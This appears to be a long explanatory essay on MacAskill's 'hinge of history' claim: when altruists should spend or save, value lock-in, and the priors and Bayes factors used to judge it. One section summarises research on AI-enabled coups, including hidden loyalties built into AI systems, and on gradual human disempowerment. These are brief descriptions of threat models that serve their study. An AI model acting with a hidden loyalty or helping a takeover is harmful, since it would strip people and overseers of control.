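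The ideal plan might be to save until just before lock-in, when people know most and the fund is largest, and then spend everything. This could fail because the point of no return may come long before lock-in is complete. Money could also lose its influence. If an AI company doubled in size every year for ten years, it would grow about 1,000-fold while the fund grew 1.6-fold, and a government that ran its own AI project might not care about donations at all. Most projects take years to have an effect, so a near date is a problem for people who act now too. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a 2026 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether short timelines give people more influence.

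Another commenter suggested saving in ordinary times and spending heavily whenever the evidence for a crucial moment is stronger than people expect to see again for a long while, even if it is far from conclusive. This rule doesn't require knowing when the crucial moment will come. MacAskill doesn't recommend saving forever either, because he expects learning to slow down eventually and because every generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

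### Leaving the problem to better-informed AI

AI could greatly shorten the wait for better knowledge. If it produced a century of progress in ten years, an altruist who waited a decade might learn as much as they otherwise would have in a hundred years. It might then seem sensible to work only on alignment and let superintelligent AI handle everything else.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this plan for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. But they reject it as a general policy, for reasons that also limit MacAskill's earlier argument for waiting.

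Some opportunities will close before the better advice arrives. Countries are likely to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted for nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years. Worse, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later, wiser AI could not restore the balance of power if that group controlled it.

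Ignorance can even be an advantage. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead in superintelligence, both have a reason to agree that the winner will share the benefits. Suppose a fifth of the world's future resources would give a government 80% of everything it wants. It would then prefer a guaranteed fifth to a 20% chance of getting everything, which would give it only 20% of what it wants on average. Once one side has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing. The inductive argument assumes that people are better off knowing more, but here learning who has won would remove the chance to make a deal.

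People can also act now to make waiting safer. For instance, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until there has been time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern space. Such an agreement would use influence today but leave most of the decision to better-informed people.

MacAskill's view of the present has also changed. 80,000 Hours titled part of a later interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

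### Only the times that resources can reach

Greg Lewis, another commenter on the 2019 post, pointed out that someone deciding whether to act or save only needs to compare the present with times their resources can reach, perhaps the next thousand years, rather than with all of history. Nobody can send money back to 1600 or count on sending it a million years ahead.

MacAskill accepts that this is what matters for action, so he considers a restricted hinge claim, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. There might be billions or hundreds of billions of them. If there are 100 billion, a random one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the top million, which is much higher than the chance in a civilisation that fills the galaxy.

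He still thinks the restricted claim is unlikely. Growth is unusually fast now and humanity lives on a single planet, but both could remain true for centuries, so they are evidence that the next few centuries are influential rather than the present in particular. Fast change can also make this a bad time for patient altruists. In a stable world they can find cheap long-term projects that everyone else neglects, but when technology changes quickly, their plans soon become obsolete.

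MacAskill gives several reasons not to drop the larger question. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence implies that its arrival is the decisive moment for all time, so doubts about the unrestricted claim also apply to that account. We can also learn from the past which kinds of event matter. If the founding of the world religions was unusually influential, the founding of later ideologies may be too. Even a very small chance that a fund lasts beyond 1,000 years could be important, because by then it might own a significant share of the world's wealth.

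The restricted claim depends heavily on when lock-in happens. If it happens in 2100, the claim requires only that people today have more influence than people in the next seven decades or so, since later people will have little left to influence. If it happens in 2900, the claim requires that people today have more influence than people in the next nine centuries or so, who will probably know more. Whether someone in 1600 had more influence than someone today matters for the claim that this century is unique, but not for what anyone should do now.

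### Where spending ends and investing begins

All of this assumes that one can tell spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, and Mogensen asks what else counts. Paying someone else to recruit altruists seems to count too, and so does helping existing altruists into more powerful jobs. If investment means any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, then everything an altruist does for the distant future is investment, and there is no choice between spending and investing.

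Work that spreads values is the hardest to classify. In his paper, MacAskill treats it as a possible source of direct influence in 1600. But in the comments on his earlier post, he had said that spreading a religion is a mixture of direct influence and passing resources on, and closer to the latter. He concluded that he should remove the period when the major religions formed from his list of especially influential times. The European of 1600 may have had a great deal of influence or very little, depending on how we classify spreading values.

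Mogensen also points out that the historical trend may be irrelevant to whether we should spend now or save. Suppose that, whether spent or saved, a sum of money could do 1 unit of good in 1600 and 100 units today. Direct spending and saving have both become 100 times as valuable, which gives no reason to prefer saving. The trend would favour waiting only if it showed that the gap between the two was changing. MacAskill compares the value of spending at different times, but does not compare spending with saving at each time.

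This objection weakens the inductive argument more than the practical case for waiting. A donor can compare particular plans without labelling them. The money could pay for a campaign for a new law this year, train students who will be in senior posts in 2045, or sit in a fund until then. Each plan has to take effect before lock-in, so an early lock-in date counts against training students as much as it does against the fund. If the date is distant, spreading ideas may be the best option. In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill says that creating ideas that spread has a good record of long-run influence, whereas affecting events a century or two ahead is generally very hard.

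### How few people might hold it

About 8 billion people are alive now. Even if they included all of the million most influential people who will ever live, only one in 8,000 of them would be in that group. The hinge of history claim can therefore be true of some people alive today, but not of most.

Recent work on AI suggests that the number could be far smaller than a million. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for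 AI to help willing people who already have some power.

Everyone might also gradually lose influence. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise. As AI becomes better than people at running companies, governments and cultural life, these need human participation less and less. People hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, and end up with little control over the whole. If competition forces even people who would rather keep control to do this, as Dean Ball also fears, the heads of AI companies might have much less influence than they seem to.

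A coup and gradual disempowerment pose different threats to the idea that people alive now can use their influence. After a coup, a handful of people would have nearly all of that influence. Under gradual disempowerment, what happens now could still determine the future, but perhaps nobody would be able to choose the outcome.

AI companies already make some of the relevant choices when they write down how their systems should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under that constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such documents could matter a great deal, because standards set now might carry over to superintelligent advisers. They give the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and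 the president. Someone has to decide in advance what it should do if the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional, and how sure it has to be before it refuses.

A few people at a few companies write these rules for systems that a very large number of people use, which gives them a lot of influence. But their control is incomplete. Training may fail to produce the behaviour the document describes, a government could demand a different version for its own use, and later management could rewrite the rules. Publishing the rules gives outsiders some influence, because they can object to a rule or point out when a model breaks it. But they can't rule out a hidden loyalty unless someone outside the company can check the model itself.

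Outsiders may have more influence over who makes the decisions than over the decisions. Voters and boards choose many of the people who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. Legislators can spread data centres across several democratic countries and require companies to give more than a few people access to advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. Acting on that agreement will be harder once it is clear who would benefit from a takeover, because those people will use their growing power to resist.

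Outsiders' ideas can also reach the people in charge. MacAskill attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and he told 80,000 Hours that they frustrated him because he expected the work to have little impact. He now considers it enormously influential, and says most people who use its ideas don't know where they came from. This shows that a few academics could shape how others think about AI, but not that they could control the effects. Writing about the dangers of a powerful technology may encourage some readers to build it.

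Influence could vary widely among outsiders. Suppose 1,000 insiders hold 99% of the influence over a lock-in and everyone else shares the remaining 1%. The average outsider then has about one 800-billionth of the total. But if a campaign by 100 people accounts for a tenth of that 1%, each of them has one 100,000th of the total, which is about 8 million times the average outsider's share and about 1% of an insider's. An outsider could therefore be one of the most influential people in history while having far less say than a middling official or company executive.

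The best time to act may also differ between the two groups. People who expect to stay in power can wait until they know more and still act on it. Outsiders depend on elections, treaties, public rules and rivalry between powerful groups, and these may stop working long before anyone's values become permanent. Outsiders are probably better off acting earlier, while the people in charge still need their support, even though they will know less.

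## Can the lock-in argument overcome the long odds against living at the most influential time?

Even if one generation settles the values of all later ones, there may be a vast number of generations, and people in many periods have believed that theirs was the decisive one. In his base-rate argument, MacAskill concludes from this that anyone who comes to believe they live at the hinge of history should first suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Whether he is right depends largely on how improbable the claim was to begin with, and estimates of that differ by a factor of millions.

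### Priors and Bayes factors

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. The Bayes factor measures how strongly that evidence supports the claim:

Bayes factor = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. For example, if a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is positive for 99% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't, a positive result has a Bayes factor of 99. It changes the odds from 1:999 to 99:999, so despite this good evidence, the patient still has only a 9% chance of being ill.

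In a footnote, MacAskill defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, which already include the prior. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because his figures are right for the standard definition.

### Where one in 100 million comes from

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this principle, people should reason as if they were picked at random from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. If all you know is that you are one of 20 guests at a party, the chance that you are the one the host most admires is one in 20. A random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its 100 funniest people.

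If the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, with a billion people living in each century, there would be 10,000 trillion more people. If people also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people per star, there would be a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If instead 10 billion people lived in each century for only a million years, there would be 100 trillion people, and the chance would still be one in 100 million.

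Raising a probability from one in 100 million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". Bayes factors multiply when the evidence is independent, so 15 such trials would be enough. But the arguments for lock-in are not independent, since many of them rely on the same assumptions about AI. MacAskill also considered them weak because they were informal, few outsiders had examined them closely, and they mostly lacked data, trends or well-understood mechanisms to support them.

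His figure of one in 100 million is the product of two probabilities. Out of 100 trillion people, about one in 12,500 is alive today, and at most one in 8,000 of those can be among the million most influential. Evidence that lock-in is near would not change the one in 8,000. To be 10% confident that they are among that million, people would also need evidence about their own position, such as a senior job at an AI company, which is easy to check. The lock-in argument only has to raise the chance that this is the decisive generation from one in 12,500 to 10%, which takes a Bayes factor of about 1,400.

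### The ordered deck of cards

A very low prior is not always a reason for doubt. When you shuffle a deck and deal it face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Even if you had thought there was only a one in a million chance that somebody had arranged the deck this way, that explanation would still be about 10⁶² times more probable than a lucky shuffle.

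MacAskill calls claims of this kind "fishy" because they are improbable and another explanation would make the same evidence unsurprising. For the hinge of history claim, the other explanation is bad reasoning. Current events are much easier to notice than future ones, which involve technologies nobody has heard of. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill, also have a motive to overstate the danger. People have often overestimated the dangers of new technology before, such as trains and bicycles.

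MacAskill's best example is Li Si, an adviser who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, writing, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* roughly estimates how often a century would look like the hinge of history without being it. If this century were the hinge, people would almost certainly see evidence of it. If it were not, MacAskill guesses there would still be a 1% chance of similar evidence, as if one of the last 100 centuries had given people strong reasons to think they were at the hinge. He considers 1% generous to the hinge claim, because the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have seemed decisive. The resulting Bayes factor is at most 100.

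This estimate depends on which false alarms are comparable. Li Si was right that Qin could unite China, although the dynasty collapsed soon after it did. He was wrong about how that opportunity ranked against all others. He also had no way to keep an empire's values fixed after its rulers died, whereas the lock-in argument includes a specific method. False alarms that include such a method may be much rarer than one in 100 centuries, but nobody can measure their rate because no earlier period had similar evidence.

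Another explanation is that people who seem to live at the hinge are in a computer simulation. Later civilisations might simulate the most important period in their history far more often than any other, just as historians write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. MacAskill prefers the more ordinary explanation that the arguments for living at the hinge are not very strong. Shulman replied that simulations may not matter much for deciding what to do. If people at the real hinge could affect 10⁶⁰ future lives and later civilisations simulated them 10⁵⁰ times, the originals would still have nearly all the influence.

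### Using the prior against the theory, or the theory against the prior

MacAskill also uses the low prior to argue against Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. If superintelligence decides the whole future, as they hold, and is coming soon, people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Anyone who can't believe this conclusion has to reject the account. Claiming only that the present is very important doesn't avoid the problem, because the account implies more than that.

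*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* suggests that if a prior makes such accounts almost impossible before anyone has examined them, the prior itself may be wrong. It also suggests assuming a less permanent lock-in, one that ends after a time that is moderate by cosmic standards. This would leave room for later periods to be more influential, but it would not make the numbers much less extreme. With 10 billion people per century, 100 trillion people would still live during a million-year lock-in.

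### Ord's falling prior

Ord agrees that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably could not overcome it. But in a comment on the 2019 post, he argues that the prior should not treat all centuries alike. Some events, such as extinction and value lock-in, can happen only once, so the chance of one happening in a given century should be lower for later centuries.

Ord quantifies this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If an event could have happened in each of n periods and did not, its chance in the next period is 1/(n + 2). Ord slightly prefers a version based on the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1 and puts the chance at 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about one in 2,000 under Laplace's rule,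 or one in 4,000 under the Jeffreys version.

Ord prefers to count lives rather than centuries, because more people means more chances for something decisive to happen. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If the next century counts as a twentieth of history so far, the chance rises to about one in 20 or one in 40.

The next table shows how much depends on this choice. The last column uses MacAskill's estimate of the strongest reasonable Bayes factor.

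| Claim and method | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is among the top million of 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
| This century is the most influential of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| A decisive event happens this century, counting centuries (Jeffreys) | 1 in 4,000 | 440 | 2.4% |
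| The same, counting centuries (Laplace) | 1 in 2,000 | 220 | 4.8% |
| The same, counting lives (Jeffreys) | 1 in 40 | 4.3 | 72% |
| The same, counting lives (Laplace) | 1 in 20 | 2.1 | 84% |

The same evidence can therefore leave the claim almost certainly false or probably true. The rows also describe different claims, since MacAskill's figures are about how a person or century ranks against all others, while Ord's are about whether a certain kind of event happens. The two claims are close if lock-in is what makes a century influential, because people have almost no influence over values after lock-in. But lock-in could also happen without anyone being able to affect the result.

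### MacAskill's objections and Ord's answers

In reply, MacAskill objected that Ord's method seemed to make three extraordinary claims ordinary: that almost everything about the future gets decided at one point, that this point is now, and that hardly anyone has noticed.

He also objected that the result depends on when one starts counting. If the count begins with the industrial revolution, about 250 years ago, Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of a decisive event this century. If it begins with the first mammals, about 200 million years ago, the chance is one in two million. Ord accepted that this is a problem, but pointed out that it matters less when counting lives rather than years, because so few people were alive for most of human history.

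The start date is a particular problem for lock-in. If lock-in requires AGI, 2,000 centuries without lock-in are no evidence about how likely it will be once AGI exists. If we count from the arrival of AGI, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-two chance of lock-in in the first century, but that isn't a serious forecast, because it results only from having no record. The rule can show that the prior need not be tiny, but it can't replace evidence about what people would do with AGI.

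MacAskill's next objection was that Ord's probabilities don't add up to one. If one of three people must be the most influential, Laplace's rule gives the first a chance of 1/2, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. The rule gives equally strange results for strength, since the first person who ever lived would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest ever.

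Ord answered that he would not use the rule for every superlative when the total population is known, but he would use it when the future population is very uncertain or when an event at one time prevents it from happening later. For an event that may never happen, the missing quarter is the chance that it has not happened by the end of the third life. Another commenter made a similar distinction, which separates lock-in, a first occurrence, from being the most influential person, a maximum. The first year in which anyone was named Steve probably came early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could come much later.

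MacAskill also worried that the rule could be applied to too many hypotheses. It would give the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values as to a lock-in of Kantian values, or of any values at all. If 20 specific kinds each had a 5% chance, some lock-in this century would be certain. Ord agreed that setting a starting probability for each kind of event requires other knowledge. He would then use the rule only to reduce that probability as time passed without the event.

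Ord thought it was a worse problem that MacAskill's prior proves too much. If extinction or permanent lock-in were going to happen in the next century, it would not be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential ever. So a prior that makes the present almost certainly not the most influential time must also make these events almost impossible, even after considering the evidence. Ord compared this to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who claims to know which of two physics theories is true just by counting observers. Whether AI can keep its goals should likewise be answered by studying AI rather than by estimating how many people might live in other galaxies.

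But the simplest form of Ord's own prior implies that the decisive event should already have happened, with only about a one in 2,000 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without it. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it was enough to rule the prior out.

One could give both priors some weight, such as 10% to the Laplace rule that counts lives and 90% to a prior that makes an early lock-in practically impossible. Under the Laplace rule, the chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now was only about one in 21, so the rule's weight falls to about 0.5%. The chance of a decisive event this century is then about one in 4,000. Even after this reduction, a small initial weight on a falling prior lowers the required Bayes factor from millions to hundreds.

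A third commenter preferred to mix many simple patterns, including steady, rising and falling influence. For a civilisation with a big future, this gave a more than 50% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and about a 2% chance that it would come in the next ten centuries, or about 0.2% per century.

In his later paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but thinks this should count as evidence and not be part of the prior. The final probability is the same either way, as long as one doesn't count the fact twice, but the choice affects how one describes the challenge. A Bayes factor of 10 million sounds unattainable if it has to come entirely from arguments about AI, but much of it could come from knowing how early in history we live.

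### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen finds a different problem with the tiny prior. MacAskill's calculation assumes that an enormous number of people will live, but Parfit thought the present was special partly because humanity might soon die out. The calculation could allow for both possibilities by assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous. It would then be a mistake, however, to calculate the prior by dividing one million by that expected number.

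Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. If N were known, the chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since N is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N over its possible values, E(1/N), not 1 divided by the average of N, 1/E(N).

Suppose the total number of people is equally likely to be 10 billion or 100 trillion. The average is about 50 trillion, and dividing one million by that gives one in 50 million. But the chance of being in the top million is one in 10,000 if the total is 10 billion and one in 100 million if it is 100 trillion. Those two chances average about one in 20,000, which is 2,500 times higher than one in 50 million.

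In Mogensen's example, the 7.7 billion people alive now have a 10% chance of being the final generation. That makes the prior at least one in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

This is an effective defence of Parfit's view, but it does little for the Value Lock-In view. The higher prior comes almost entirely from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us, so that a million people are a large share of the total. Lock-in is supposed to give people today influence over the lives of trillions, which requires humanity to survive and N to be vast. In Mogensen's example, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If 100 trillion people would then live, the chance that humanity both survives and a given person is among the most influential million is still only about one in 110 million.

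A commenter on the 2019 post raised the same difficulty for Ord, whose prior also gives most of its probability to short futures. Ord replied that a future with twice as many people is about half as likely on his prior, so the larger number at stake cancels out the lower probability. Without an upper limit on population, the expected number of future people is infinite. This may justify work to protect a long future even if it is unlikely, but it doesn't make a long future more likely. Ord called the result potentially brittle because it depends on extremely large populations remaining possible.

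Mogensen also considers comparing people today only with those who lived before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. MacAskill can't make much use of this, because his argument from growing knowledge implies that people today are more influential than anyone before them. He accepts that claim, despite its low prior, after looking at history. If historical evidence can overcome that low prior, it is hard to insist that evidence about AI could never overcome the low prior against living at the most influential time of all.

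### Who counts after lock-in

N also depends on who belongs to the reference class. Most minds after lock-in might be AI systems. Those that are conscious and can wonder about their place in history seem to be observers as much as people are, but perhaps the AI officials of a lasting institution should not count if they have no experiences. It is unclear whether a million identical copies of one guard would count as a million observers or one.

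A lock-in could even leave very few people to count. If people stopped ageing and almost nobody was born, 10 billion people might live for millions of years. Adding the roughly 100 billion who lived before them gives about 110 billion, so the chance of being one of the 8 billion people alive today would be about one in 14. If a trillion trillion AI systems also counted, the chance would be about one in 100 trillion. Counting years of life instead of people would also make the chance tiny, because the people who stopped ageing would have nearly all the years.

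MacAskill noted that a uniform prior can be applied to different groups without contradiction. A random Scot has about a one in 5 million chance of being the funniest person in Scotland and a one in 7.5 billion chance of being the funniest in the world, and these odds are consistent because the questions are different. In the same way, the odds of being the most influential human differ from the odds of being the most influential mind. But this makes it harder to use the prior against lock-in, because someone can change it from one in 14 to one in 100 trillion by counting AI systems as observers, without changing any belief about what will happen.

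The choice matters more when one is unsure how long the future will be. A random person is 500 times more likely to be alive now if 200 billion people ever live than if 100 trillion do. So if the two totals seemed equally likely at first, learning how early we live would make the smaller one 500 times more probable than the larger one. This is the Doomsday argument, and it would count against any lock-in followed by a vast number of observers. MacAskill avoids it by also accepting the self-indication assumption, which philosophers disagree about. That assumption gives more prior weight to worlds with more people, which exactly cancels the effect.

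### What the date on the calendar does to the odds

The self-sampling assumption, in the version MacAskill quotes, places a person at random "within each possible world". It leaves open the crucial question of how probable each world is.

Suppose there are two possible histories, each with 100 trillion people in generations of 8 billion. Lock-in happens during our lifetimes in one and thousands of generations later in the other. Suppose also that everything we know about AI and politics makes the early lock-in 10% likely. In either history, someone who did not know the date would have a one in 12,500 chance of living in the last generation before lock-in.

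That person now learns that the year is 2026. In both histories, the people alive in 2026 make up one in 12,500 of the population, so the date doesn't favor either history, and the early lock-in is still 10% likely. But if the early lock-in is real, the person belongs to the decisive generation. Learning the date therefore raises the chance of belonging to it from one in 12,500 to 10%, a Bayes factor of about 1,400. With a trillion trillion people, the chance would still rise to 10%, but the Bayes factor would be much larger.

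So the lock-in argument needs evidence that lock-in will come early rather than late, not evidence strong enough to overcome the number of people who will ever live. MacAskill could answer that 10% is far too high, because every generation should start with an equal chance of being the decisive one. But equal chances are an extra assumption about how history works that doesn't follow from the self-sampling assumption. That assumption about history is also hard to defend for an event that can happen only once, as Ord and Shulman argue.

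If lock-in ever happens, the generation living just before it could make the same argument as MacAskill and conclude that it almost certainly was not living at the most influential time. If every generation reasoned this way, nearly all of them would be right, but the one that was wrong would have the most to lose. The low base rate is therefore a good reason to demand evidence, but evidence about when the necessary technology will arrive should still count.

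MacAskill's own strongest argument for the importance of the present is also about timing. The world economy cannot keep growing at today's rate for long. So he argues that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 or so years around now. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives this century a 0.1% chance. Evidence that AGI will arrive in the next few decades is a reason to give this century a larger share.

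His suspicion of bad reasoning still applies, because the 10% in the example depends on an argument that could hide a mistake at any step. Data can show how fast AI is improving, but there is much less evidence on whether an AI's goals would stay stable for a million years, or whether anyone would want them to. Still, doubt about one's reasoning usually justifies only a moderate discount. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole argument for an early lock-in is worthless, in which case the right probability is 0.1%. The overall probability then falls from 10% to about 5%. To bring it down to 0.2%, one would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was worthless.

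The odds are less extreme for practical decisions. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* describes a case in which altruists should spend heavily during one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years. The prior chance of being in that period now is one in 50, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 5 would raise it to 10%.

### How MacAskill's view has changed

In a footnote to the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time ever at between 0.1% and 1%, figures he called "very made-up and very unstable". Even the low end is 100 times his prior of one in 100,000. He raised his estimate mainly because people today live so early in history, on one planet and in a time of rapid growth.

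By 2025 he was giving much more weight to detailed arguments about particular technologies. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had previously favoured expecting broad trends to continue and the present to be ordinary. He had been informally comparing the two approaches' predictions, and thought the detailed arguments had been more accurate about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had done the comparison more formally, and acknowledged that many of the best forecasters did not share his views.

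He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly. Researchers could now test how well models did machine-learning research and had measured rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. This partly answers his earlier complaint that the case for a hinge lacked data and trends. He added that the next five to ten years may be special because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, and the accompanying jump in investment can happen only once.

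These reasons concern when powerful AI will arrive more than whether it will lock in anyone's values. MacAskill addressed lasting effects a few months later in his Forethought essay, where he estimated that a third of the uncertainty about the future's value will be resolved this century. The 2019 figure was the probability that no other time offers an altruist as much influence, so the later estimate doesn't update it. A later century could offer more influence even if this one resolves a third of the uncertainty.

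The two figures are still hard to reconcile if his estimate means that there is a one in three chance that this century settles everything. There would then be about a one in three chance that later centuries have nothing left to settle. Someone who believed that could keep the 2019 figure only by thinking that people now almost certainly cannot influence the outcome, or that some earlier generation had more influence over it.
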